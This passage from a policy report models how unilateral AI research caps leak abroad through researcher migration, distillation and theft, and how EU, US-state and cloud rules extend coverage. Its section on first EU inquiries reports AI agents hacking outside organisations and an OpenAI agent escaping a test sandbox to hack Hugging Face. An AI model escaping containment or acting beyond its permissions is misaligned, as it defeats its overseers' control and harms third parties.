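| A year's work there finishes | 9 days late | 1 day late |
| Research speed in the country they join | 11.8 percent higher | 1.1 percent higher |
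| A year's work there finishes | 39 days early | 4 days early |

If 500 of the world's 12,000 researchers move to a country with fewer researchers than the one they left, they matter much more to the country they join. A one-economy model would show no change, since the worldwide total stays the same.

In the country that passed the law, these departures add little to the slowdown caused by the law itself. In the earlier example of a 40 percent cut in research compute, also losing 5 percent of the researchers would raise the slowdown at home from 22.5 percent to 24.5 percent under high dependence and to 22.7 percent under low dependence.

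#### Know-how that leaves with people

Counting researchers misses differences in their tacit knowledge, the know-how that nobody has written down. Some may remember which promising experiments failed, or how to keep a large training run from going wrong. The Hoover Institution (2026) found 356 authors across seven of DeepSeek's main papers, but only 31 had worked on all seven. If those 31 left, DeepSeek would lose less than a tenth of these authors but probably a much larger share of its know-how.

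Suppose the 500 researchers in the example can warn their new colleagues about dead ends that would have wasted two months. The receiving country saves those two months once, whether $a$ is 0.5 or 0.05. Under low dependence, that is far more than the four days a year it gains from their labour. The country they left loses little of this knowledge if their former colleagues have it too. A modeller should therefore treat the knowledge as a one-time improvement in the receiving country's algorithms, without an equal reduction in the country they left.

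In the AI Futures Model, a company that lost the people who choose its experiments would have lower research taste. A 10 percent drop in taste would reduce research effort by 10 percent, no matter how many coders and chips the company still had.

#### When people leave and when they matter

Migration builds up slowly, while the importance of human labour, $a$, falls during takeoff. Suppose 1 percent of researchers have left when takeoff starts and $a$ is 0.5, and 10 percent have left when it is nearly over and $a$ is 0.05. Research is about half a percent slower in both cases, because the fall in $a$ offsets the additional departures.

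A researcher who joins a foreign developer early in takeoff can help it for the whole period, but the developer has less to learn from a new arrival's tacit knowledge once AI systems choose experiments better than people do. If AI acquires some kinds of taste slowly, as ronbodkin assumes, a few experienced people would stay valuable for longer, even after AI has taken over the coding. A law requiring people to understand and supervise the research would have the same effect.

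### Moving to China or to a friendlier country

An American researcher who wants to escape a rule would usually find it easier to move to Britain or Canada than to China. Akcigit and colleagues found that the largest flows of inventors in their data were between the United States and those two countries. They also found that inventors at multinational companies responded more to taxes than other inventors did. An AI company with an office in London or Toronto could let researchers move while keeping their employer, their language and many of their colleagues. But if the rule also applies to the company's foreign offices, researchers would have to find a foreign employer as well.

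Neither Britain nor Canada was attracting large numbers of AI researchers in 2025. According to Stanford HAI's data, Britain gained a net of about five AI authors and inventors a month, and Canada lost seven.

For most researchers without ties to China, moving there means working in a second language with less access to advanced chips. But researchers from China who go back return to their own language and often their families. Matt Sheehan told KrASIA that five or ten years ago these researchers had to come to the United States to do the best research, but that China now offers many opportunities at the forefront. Yao Shunyu, a top researcher at OpenAI, moved to the Chinese company Tencent and became its chief AI scientist.

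Chinese developers also depend less on returnees than they used to. Of the 271 DeepSeek authors whose careers the Hoover Institution could trace, 145 had never worked or studied at an institution outside China. Tighter American immigration rules might therefore harm the United States more than China. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, quoted in The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025), says a wider crackdown on Chinese researchers would threaten American companies' edge. A government that passed an AI law and also made its foreign researchers feel unwelcome could easily mistake the effect of one policy for that of the other.

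Ten of the 100 researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed moved to China in six years, or about 1.7 percent a year. In 2019, 27 percent of the leading researchers at American institutions had studied in China as undergraduates. As a rough estimate, if a rule tripled the rate at which this group moves to China, the United States would lose about 1.4 percent of its leading researchers to China each year, well below the 5 percent in the worked example.

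But even a few departures can matter. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, then returned to China and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. The company has since raised more than $1 billion, and many American start-ups now build on its Kimi models.

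## Knowledge passing from the regulated leader to its followers

Yang took what he had learned in America back to China, but knowledge can also cross a border without anyone moving. Developers read their rivals' papers, train models on the outputs of rival models, and sometimes steal secrets.

The passing of knowledge from the regulated leader to its followers is called diffusion. It can make the leakage rate of a unilateral rule negative, the opposite of the usual worry, because a follower with less to copy also slows down. How much and how soon the follower slows depends on how much it copies.

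### How a follower catches up

Gan gives the follower two sources of progress. It does its own research, and it also closes a fixed fraction of the gap with the leader each month. In the simplest version,

$$\text{follower's speed} = a + \delta G$$

Here $a$ is the speed of the follower's own research, $G$ is the gap in capability, and $\delta$ is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month.

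In the earlier invented example, the leader and the follower both advanced by 10 points a year, and the follower got 2 from research and 8 from copying. Suppose the gap is 5 points. The leader was at the follower's current level six months ago, so its raw lead is six months. Diffusion closes about 13 percent of the gap each month.

Now suppose the leader stops completely. The follower has less to copy as the gap shrinks, so it slows down and takes longer to catch up than the six months it would need at its current speed.

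| Months since the leader stopped | Gap, in points | Follower's speed, in points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 6.7 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

The follower needs 12 months, twice the raw lead. Gan calls this the catch-up time, and it follows from the equation above. Once the leader has stopped, the gap shrinks at the follower's speed, so $\dot{G} = -(a + \delta G)$. The solution is

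$$G(t) = \left(G_0 + \frac{a}{\delta}\right)e^{-\delta t} - \frac{a}{\delta}$$

where $G_0$ is the gap when the leader stops and $t$ is the number of months since. Setting $G$ to zero and solving for the time gives

$$T = \frac{\ln(1+u)}{\delta}, \qquad u = \frac{\delta G_0}{a}$$

$T$ is the catch-up time, and $u$ is the progress the follower was getting from diffusion divided by the progress it was getting from its own research. In the example, $u$ is 4. The natural logarithm of 5 is 1.61, and dividing that by 0.133 gives 12.1 months.

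If the follower was keeping pace before the leader stopped, the raw lead is $G_0/(a+\delta G_0)$, and so

$$\frac{T}{\text{raw lead}} = \frac{(1+u)\ln(1+u)}{u}$$

A follower that copies nothing has a $u$ of zero, and its catch-up time equals the raw lead. For any other follower, the ratio of catch-up time to raw lead is above 1 and rises the more the follower copies.

### How far the leader can slow down

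A law will more often slow the leader than stop it. If the leader advances at a steady speed $\nu$, the gap moves toward

$$G^* = \frac{\nu - a}{\delta}$$

This is below zero, so that the follower can overtake, only if the leader is slower than the follower's own research.

In the example, when the leader slows from 10 points a year to 6, its lead shrinks from 5 points toward 2.5. Measured in months at the leader's current speed, the raw lead only falls from six to five. But the catch-up time falls by a third, from 12 months to about 8, so a government that watched only the raw lead would overestimate its remaining room to pause later.

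Gan's full model adds growing compute and AI that speeds up research. At full speed, the leader spends half its compute on capability research. Gan finds that it could cut that share to about 0.86 percent without losing the lead. If it instead spent only 0.5 percent on capability research and a quarter of its compute on safety, it would be overtaken after about 20 months.

The 0.86 percent is so low because the follower does so little research in this model. When the follower has nearly caught up, it has almost nothing left to copy, so whichever country puts more compute into research pulls ahead. Gan's follower does only as much research of its own as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would support. China has about a ninth of America's compute. If China devoted half of that to research and used it as efficiently as American developers do, the lowest safe share for America would be 5.6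 percent.

The 15 percent cap is well above that level. The AI Futures Project's stricter proposal would leave 5 percent for capability research, slightly below it, though the project expected the required safety research to contribute an equal amount.

A follower with more compute also catches up faster. Gan tests a follower that has as much compute as the leader, copies nothing, and is still six months behind. If the leader stops, this follower catches up in 4.4 months, because it repeats the leader's last six months of work with more chips than the leader had at the time. With half the leader's compute and no copying, it would need six months.

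### Where the 80 percent comes from

Gan inferred, rather than measured, how much Chinese developers learn from American ones. He used two judgements from the AI Futures Project, that the follower is four to eight months behind and that it would need about 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. With a raw lead of six months, the catch-up time is twice the lead, which requires a $u$ of about 3.9. Diffusion then supplies $u/(1+u)$ of the follower's progress, or 80 percent, close to the 81 percent in his full model.

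The share of the follower's progress that diffusion supplies is sensitive to the raw lead. If the catch-up time stays at 12 months, a lead of four months implies a share of 94 percent, and a lead of eight months implies 58 percent.

Suppose Chinese developers halved the American lead from eight months to four by doing better research of their own. A forecaster who kept the catch-up time fixed at 12 months would wrongly conclude that they had become far more dependent on America. To avoid this error, the forecaster would have to change the catch-up time as well, but nobody can observe it because no leader has ever stopped.

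Another rough estimate uses compute. In Gan's model, research elasticity is 0.5, so a follower with a ninth of the leader's compute does its own research a third as fast. To keep pace from six months behind, it must progress at about 71 percent of the leader's speed at the same level of capability, so diffusion would have to supply a little over half of its progress. Interpolating between Gan's cases gives a catch-up time of roughly eight and a half months.

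That could be too low, because China's chips are spread over several competing companies. It seems reasonable to put the share of progress that comes from diffusion between half and four fifths, but this range depends on a model and a few assumed inputs.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The raw lead is easier to measure than diffusion because anyone can test released models. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index that gives more weight to differences on harder tests. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones on this index by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

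In May 2026, CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind American models. DeepSeek's own published results put it level with American models only two months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that aren't public. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78. On a well-known public test of science questions, the scores were 90 and 96. A developer can prepare a model for tests it knows about, so private tests are probably the better guide.

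Then Yang's company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that the model had "all but erased" the American lead. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks after new models from Moonshot and Alibaba. Alibaba owns the newspaper that published Chow's article.

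More careful comparisons found a longer lead. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, estimated Kimi K3's position on Epoch AI's index and put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the US frontier, or about six months behind when comparing long-run trends. On a different index, which gives more weight to everyday coding and office tasks, the gap between trends was under three months. Government testers at UK AISI and CAISI concluded in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the model was significantly worse at hacking than the newest American models.

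Some popular figures for the lead can't be converted into months. Caixin Global (2026) reported Stanford HAI's finding that the top American model was 2.7 percent ahead of the top Chinese one. That gap could be two weeks or a year, depending on how fast scores on the test rise.

The AI Futures Project's range of four to eight months still looks about right for released models. By late November, some observers expected the lead to grow. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind as Washington cracked down on distillation and chip exports.

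The lead inside the companies could be longer. scaling01 thinks American developers were holding back their best models when Kimi K3 came out, which made China look closer than it was. Outsiders also can't distil a model they can't use.

scaling01 also estimates how long a Chinese developer will take to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The central estimates range from 8.6 to 11 months after its release, well above the gap of around five months for Kimi K3. This resembles Gan's result that catch-up takes longer than the raw lead, but it doesn't confirm it. scaling01's forecast is longer because American models have been improving faster than Chinese ones, whereas in Gan's model the extra time comes from the leader stopping.

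### What distillation adds

Distillation is the best-documented form of diffusion. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model made by Alibaba. The case comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

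Developers can also have a stronger model clean their training data, show its reasoning step by step, or grade a weaker model's work while the weaker model learns. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that grading becomes more valuable as tasks get harder. Judging whether a model has correctly converted a large program to another programming language, for example, takes a very capable grader.

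CNAS cites a report by Anthropic that three Chinese developers had held over 16 million exchanges with its models. One researcher estimates that these exchanges contain 150 to 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. By comparison, DeepSeek used about 6.4 billion tokens of example answers to train its R1 model.

The copying is also quick. When Anthropic released a new model during one campaign, the Chinese company MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Once one Chinese developer has trained on American outputs and released its model, the others can distil that model freely. So knowledge can spread across China even if some Chinese companies have no access to American models.

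On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies described distillation as the core of how these companies develop AI. They also wrote that DeepSeek's famously low training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of the data it had obtained through distillation. They were more cautious about Beijing's role, writing only that the campaigns were "likely with Chinese government awareness".

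A Chinese embassy spokesman called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies replied to requests for comment. In talks with American officials in July, Chinese regulators had defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments.

People on the two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Each side has an interest in its answer, because if distillation is the main reason, American companies have a stronger case for protection and Chinese companies have achieved less on their own.

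Independent evidence can't settle how much distillation helps Chinese models. CNAS says a proper test would train the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. That would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that outsiders don't have. Chinese models do relatively well on tests of coding and science and worse on abstract puzzles. Distillation would produce this pattern, but Chinese developers might also have concentrated on useful skills because they have few chips.

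CNAS argues that well-funded companies in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't put this much effort into distillation if it weren't worthwhile. This is good evidence that distillation helps, but companies would also do it for a modest gain, because querying a model costs far less than training one.

Distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for computing power. An expert at an event held by CFR, an American foreign policy institute, noted that part of the training process can't be distilled and still depends on American computing power. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, a White House official, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as American companies get better at blocking distillation.

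### Theft and open publication

Theft can transfer things that distillation can't, such as an unpublished algorithm or the finished model itself. In 2024, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow", in which stolen technology and smuggled chips keep the gap to one or two years instead of four or five. The measured gap is now much shorter, but the estimate shows how much difference theft and smuggling might make.

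Gan's equation describes theft poorly, because distillation closes part of the gap each month, while a stolen model closes nearly all of it at once. In the invented example, if the leader is still advancing 10 points a year, the follower catches up on the day of the theft but is 4 points behind a year later, because it does little research of its own. If the leader has stopped, the follower takes the lead immediately and keeps it. Theft is therefore much more dangerous to a country that pauses than to one that slows down.

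A model stolen late in takeoff would also help the follower do research. In Gan's calibration, research runs ten times as fast with AI from the end of takeoff as with AI from the beginning, given the same compute.

Open publication is the easiest form of diffusion, since the follower only has to read a paper or download a model. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so a follower doesn't need fake accounts to distil it, and its developer can't take it back after releasing it. Around the time of Kimi K3's release, 25 companies including Nvidia, Meta, OpenAI and Google urged the American government not to restrict open-weight models too early.

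Some rules that slow the leader would also speed up diffusion, because they would make companies publish more. Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results of their required safety research. If that research supplies half of the remaining American progress in capabilities, as the project assumed, up to half of that progress would be available to Chinese developers for free.

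Knowledge also flows from followers to the leader. American companies use techniques that Chinese developers invented, and they can download Chinese open-weight models. In Gan's model, only the follower learns from the other country. If it overtakes the leader, it loses its source of diffusion, and the former leader learns nothing from it.

### Would slowing America slow China?

The AI Futures Project argues that if American AI companies slowed down, Chinese companies would slow down too. American models would be less capable, so Chinese companies would gain less by distilling them. American algorithms would also be worse, so Chinese companies would gain less by stealing either the algorithms or the models.

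The size of the effect depends mainly on time. The table continues the invented example, in which the leader starts six months ahead and a law cuts its speed from 10 points a year to 6. It shows how much progress the follower loses for each point the leader loses, written as a leakage rate.

| Share of the follower's progress from diffusion | Leakage in the first year | In the second year | Does the follower overtake? |
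|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | −50 percent | −90 percent | No |
| 50 percent | −37 percent | −77 percent | No |
| 20 percent | −18 percent | −44 percent | Yes, after 21 months |

In the first year, the follower can still close most of the original gap by copying the leader, so even a follower that depends heavily on the leader loses only half as much progress as the leader. A takeoff that lasts a year may end before the slowdown has fully spread. But the follower slows substantially and never overtakes the leader, whether the diffusion share is 50 or 80 percent.

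These figures leave out the compute that moves abroad. With an elasticity of 0.5, slowing the leader by this much requires cutting its research compute by 64 percent. If America has three quarters of the world's research compute and 15 percent of the cut reappears abroad, research compute in other countries rises by 29 percent and their own research speeds up by 13 percent. The 15 percent figure is the top of the first-year range for a law that follows companies overseas.

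That would add at most about 0.3 points a year to the follower that gets 80 percent of its progress from diffusion, compared with the 2 points it loses in the first year. At 50 percent, the follower would gain up to 0.7 points and lose 1.5. At 20 percent, it would gain about 1.1 and lose 0.7, so the law would speed up its progress. If Chinese developers get at least half their progress from diffusion, an American law probably slows China on balance.

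#### What the leader has already made

One objection is that slowing the leader doesn't take back what its followers have already obtained. Chinese developers would keep the models they had stolen and the data they had distilled, and a stolen model would keep its value for longer. If the leader advances by 10 points a year, the model is 5 points out of date after six months. If the leader advances by 6 points a year, that takes ten months.

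A law that starts slowing American companies after a major theft would slow China much less than one that starts before the theft. Any later theft would still yield a worse model than it would have without the law. The AI Futures Project is right about future theft, but security matters more once a country has decided to slow down.

The effect on China also depends on whether a law restricts the release of models or the research behind them. Holding back a finished model would prevent its distillation immediately, but a research cap wouldn't limit distillation at first, because companies could still release every model they already have.

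#### More research in China

Followers might also respond by doing more research of their own. Gan acknowledges that his follower's research follows a fixed path, whatever the leader does. But a Chinese company that ran out of American outputs to copy might move people and chips to original work. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle innovation, and a Fudan University researcher quoted by CNAS has said that Chinese companies must stop relying on shortcuts. If they are right, having less to copy could make Chinese research stronger over several years.

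In the short run, compute limits how much followers can speed up their own research. With an elasticity of 0.5, a developer needs four times as much research compute to double its research speed. A developer that already uses half its chips for research could raise its speed by at most 41 percent, and only by giving up all its customers. In the example, its own research would go from 2 points a year to 2.8.

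Chinese developers can also make better use of the chips they have, and Brookings, another Washington think tank, describes them as focused on this. But War on the Rocks, a publication on security policy, argues that they can't afford the trial and error needed to discover frontier capabilities from scratch.

Losing access to American models could even slow the followers' own research. Distillation saves them compute because American data centres generate the training data. Without it, they would have to generate the data on their own chips, leaving fewer for experiments. Gan's equation adds the two sources of progress together, so it doesn't include this effect.

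More research by the follower also changes the outcome less than it seems to. If the follower doubled its own research to 4 points a year, a leader moving at 6 would still be faster, so the follower would eventually slow to 6 as well. But it would be only about two and a half months behind, and if the leader stopped, it could catch up in three months instead of eight. The follower's extra research therefore does limited harm to a government that means to slow down a little, but much more to one that hopes to pause completely later.

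#### Blocking distillation

America is also trying to block distillation. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5.

In the invented example, halving the rate of diffusion makes the follower, China, less dependent on the leader, America, only temporarily. The follower falls further behind until the gap has doubled to a full year. It then copies as much as before and advances at the leader's speed again, so slowing the leader still slows the follower. But the follower reacts more slowly. If the leader then slows from 10 points a year to 6, the leakage rate in the first year is −31 percent instead of −50 percent.

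A government that blocks distillation gets a longer lead but waits longer for its own slowdown to spread abroad. This tradeoff is good for a country worried about being overtaken, but worse for one that mainly wants the whole world to slow down within a year or two.

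## Rules that reach beyond the border

A law can slow the leader, and through it the followers, only if it binds the leader. That depends on whether the law applies to research inside the country, companies headquartered there, or any company that sells its products there.

A company can escape a law on research done inside the country by moving the research abroad, and it can escape a law on local companies by moving its legal home. It can escape a law on sales in the country only by giving up its customers there.

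Governments differ in how they can influence AI developers. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) write in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that Britain lacks both the United States' direct influence over the AI industry and the EU's power to shape markets. Most leading developers are American, so Congress can bind them regardless of how it words the law. The EU has few leading developers but many customers, so its best chance of affecting frontier AI is through rules on sales.

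### The Brussels effect

Companies sometimes follow one country's rules everywhere because that costs less than keeping a separate version for that country. This is called the Brussels effect, because EU rules have often spread this way. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the idea to AI while the EU was still drafting its AI Act. They distinguish a de facto effect, in which companies change their products abroad, from a de jure effect, in which other governments copy the law. The GDPR had both effects. They cite a finding that 58 percent of popular websites gave American users two of its main rights, to delete their data and to take it elsewhere, and they count six countries that had adopted similar rules.

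A de facto effect requires a market big enough that companies won't abandon it and a rule stricter than those elsewhere. The regulator needs the expertise to write workable rules and enforce them. Customers have to keep buying even if the rule makes the product worse or more expensive. Keeping two versions also has to be costly, which depends on how early in development they diverge. A developer can add a label for European users late in development, but a rule about training data might require a second training run.

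Suppose a company earns 100 a year, 20 of it in the EU. An EU rule lowers earnings by some percentage wherever the company follows it, and maintaining a separate European version of its product costs 3 a year.

| Cost of following the rule | Follow it everywhere | Keep two versions | Leave the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent of earnings | **98** | 96.6 | 80 |
| 10 percent | 90 | **95** | 80 |
| 30 percent, two versions impossible | 70 | – | **80** |

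The Brussels effect appears only in the first row, where the rule is cheap to follow. A cap on research belongs in the last row, because a company has one research programme for all its markets and can't slow it only for Europeans. The company will obey the cap only if it costs less than the 20 percent of earnings that the company makes in the EU. In general, a country that enforces its rules by restricting sales can't impose a research rule that costs companies a larger share of their earnings than they make in that country.

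In 2024, Meta decided not to release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to customers in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. It still developed the models and released them elsewhere. European rules affected who could use the models but didn't slow the research behind them.

### The EU AI Act in late 2026

Article 2 of the EU AI Act applies the law to any company that places an AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Act also covers foreign companies if people in the EU use the output of their AI systems. A lawyer quoted by Sifted says the new enforcement powers significantly concern American AI companies.

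According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, anyone offering a general-purpose model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Companies whose models took more than $10^{25}$ operations to train usually have further duties, such as testing for serious risks, reporting incidents and protecting the model from theft.

Several of these duties make a Brussels effect more likely, because a developer normally trains one model for the whole world and protecting it from theft only in Europe would be pointless. Siegmann and Anderljung thought an effect was likely for some general-purpose models, depending partly on whether the final law covered them, and it does. However, none of these duties directly limits how much research a company does.

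The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In the example, a company facing only a yearly fine of 3 would rather pay it than follow a rule that costs 10. The power to remove a model from the market is a stronger threat because it puts all 20 at risk. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that a Commission spokesman publicly raised this possibility in September, though only for extreme cases. The Commission wouldn't comment on which model versions were available in the EU, so it is hard to know whether companies are holding any back.

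The European Union has postponed its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as in hiring or medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moves their start from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the clearest de facto effects in this category, but the delay means nobody can properly test that forecast yet. Even the earlier new date is five months after the AI Futures Project's median forecast for when AI will be able to automate nearly all white-collar work.

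#### The first inquiries

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their AI agents hacked outside organisations, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, adds that both companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. The office is asking, among other things, whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

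A regulator in Brussels can ask American companies how they test their models, but it is less clear whether it can act on the answers. An OpenAI agent escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, but the AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers cited in Constantin's article said this exemption means the Act doesn't cover the testing.

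The Commission could reply that the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and that an agent loose on the internet is operating in those conditions. But a court might reject this argument because OpenAI meant to run the test in isolation.

### Three American states

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier developers. In *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, Crowell & Moring interprets all three as covering any developer whose models users in those states can access, which in practice means every major frontier developer in the world.

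California and New York define the reach of their laws differently. California's law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and doesn't mention where the training happens (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York limits its law to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that this limit could protect the law from challenges under the Dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that stops states from burdening trade with other states. A law that claims too much coverage might therefore be struck down, leaving the state with none. California would also struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese developer with no assets in the United States.

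So far, US states offer better evidence than the EU that governments copy each other's AI rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the third state to use the same core template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. Illinois also added yearly independent audits. Most of its law takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as New York's. When states copy each other, a company gains less by avoiding any one of them, and a company that already follows California's law has less reason to oppose a similar law elsewhere.

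### Research that never leaves the company

Laws that apply to sales work best on products that companies release. During takeoff, however, a developer can use its newest AI for research before releasing it to customers. If a law only delays releases, the developer can keep using the unreleased model to build the next one.

Leaving a market might speed up research at first. Larsen and Dean's example company uses 64 percent of its compute for research. Suppose it stopped serving Europeans and moved the freed compute, say 5 percent of its total, into research. With an elasticity of 0.5, its research would run about 4 percent faster. The lost revenue would later leave it with less money for chips, but a short takeoff might be over by then.

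The AI Act covers some internal use of AI models. In its guidelines, the Commission counts a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others. An AI that designs its developer's next commercial model might fit that description. The guidelines aren't binding, though, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

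Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the $10^{25}$ threshold, which can be before they finish training it. The notice gives regulators early warning but doesn't stop the training. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the Commission had promised to clarify developers' duties before release, but that its guidelines do not explain them in any significant detail.

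California's law covers internal use more explicitly. Large developers must plan for catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, and by default they send the state a summary of their risk assessments every three months. But the law's approach is "very light-touch" and focused on transparency, according to a California State Assembly analysis. In the coverage formula, $s$ is close to 1 but $c$, the cut in research compute, is close to zero, so the predicted slowdown is too. A forecast based only on how many companies the law binds would greatly overestimate its effect.

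A government could limit a company's internal research by letting the company sell in its market only if its research worldwide stays under a cap. None of these laws does this. Regulators would need to check how companies use their chips in other countries, perhaps through audits like those in Illinois, and companies would have to decide whether access to the market was worth accepting the cap.

### Ways to raise coverage

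#### Border adjustments

A border adjustment is a charge on imports from countries without an equivalent law. In climate policy, an importer of foreign steel pays for the carbon emitted in making it, so a steelmaker gains less by moving abroad. In the model comparison by Böhringer and colleagues, such charges lowered the average leakage rate from 12 to 8 percent. Most of the leakage remained because the charges don't stop other countries from burning more fuel when its price falls.

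The AI equivalent would be a charge on services from developers that haven't limited their research. If it also removed a third of leakage, the most likely five-year leakage rate for an American law that still applies to companies that move abroad would fall from 30 to 20 percent. With the 40 percent cut in research compute from earlier sections, a year's work would finish 1.8 months late instead of 1.5.

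Even that may be optimistic, because customs officials can't easily tell how much research compute went into an AI model, whereas they can estimate the carbon in a tonne of steel. A charge also has no effect on a Chinese developer that sells only in China, and very little on one that gives its models away.

#### Conditions on cloud services and chips

Most frontier developers rent at least some of their compute, so a government can regulate the cloud companies that supply it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compares these companies to banks, which have to identify their customers and block illegal payments. A cloud company could similarly keep records of large customers, check what they are doing and cut off those that break the rules. If these requirements applied to American cloud companies' data centres everywhere, a developer could no longer escape a research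 cap by renting from one in Malaysia.

Heim and colleagues think cloud companies can probably measure how much compute a customer uses and tell whether it is training a model or running one, without reading the customer's code. That would help enforce a cap on training runs more than a cap on research during takeoff, when AI agents do much of the research. An agent designing experiments could look to the cloud company much like one answering customers' questions.

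The United States began moving in this direction with a 2023 executive order that called for cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*).

Washington could also make a research cap a condition of buying American chips. This would work best on countries that depend on those chips and can still buy them, such as the Gulf states. It would add little pressure on China because export controls already limit which chips China can buy.

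#### Agreements among several countries

Heim and colleagues say their scheme depends on several countries adopting it, because AI development could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight. By Epoch AI's figures for the location of compute, a law in the United States alone would cover about 72 percent of the world's total, and a law adopted by every country except China would cover 90 percent. With the 40 percent cut and no leakage, the wider law would delay a year's work by 3 months instead of 2.2.

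The larger benefit is that companies would have fewer places to go. Most of the first-year leakage from a law that stops at the border comes from regulated companies renting chips abroad, and under the agreement nearly all the chips they could rent would be in countries with the same law. But the countries left out would gain more from attracting companies, so each member would have a reason to leave. For this reason, Nordhaus has proposed that members of a "climate club" put tariffs on goods from non-members. In his simulations, small tariffs were enough to hold a large group together. An agreement that includes China raises different problems, which the next section covers.

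### One law with three coverage shares

The table compares the effect of the same law, a 40 percent cut in research compute, in the EU and the United States. The first row uses Europe 2031's forecast of Europe's share of compute and Epoch AI's estimate for the United States. The other coverage shares are assumptions. The delays are for work that would otherwise take a year, with an elasticity of 0.5 and no leakage.

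| The law applies to | EU coverage | Delay from EU law | US coverage | Delay from US law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research inside the territory | 5 percent | 4 days | 72 percent | 2.2 months |
| Companies based there | 2 percent | 1.5 days | 80 percent | 2.6 months |
| Companies that sell there, if none leave | 80 percent | 2.6 months | 85 percent | 2.8 months |

A forecaster using a one-economy model would enter a worldwide cut of 0.8 percent for an EU law that applies to European companies, and 32 percent for one that applies to everyone who sells in Europe.

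For the United States, coverage is high in every row, so the choice of law matters more for its effect on leakage than on coverage. A first-year leakage rate of 25 percent, plausible for a law that stops at the border, cuts the delay in the first row to about 1.6 months. With the 7 percent rate for a law that follows companies abroad, the delay in the second row is still 2.3 months.

The EU's 2.6-month delay depends on companies staying in the European market. If companies with half of the covered compute left, the delay would fall to 1.1 months. Each company's decision depends on what its rivals do. If they all accept the cut, each keeps its European customers and its position relative to the others. But if one leaves and continues its research at full speed, the others risk losing customers everywhere to its better models, which gives them a reason to leave too.

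## What models with two countries find

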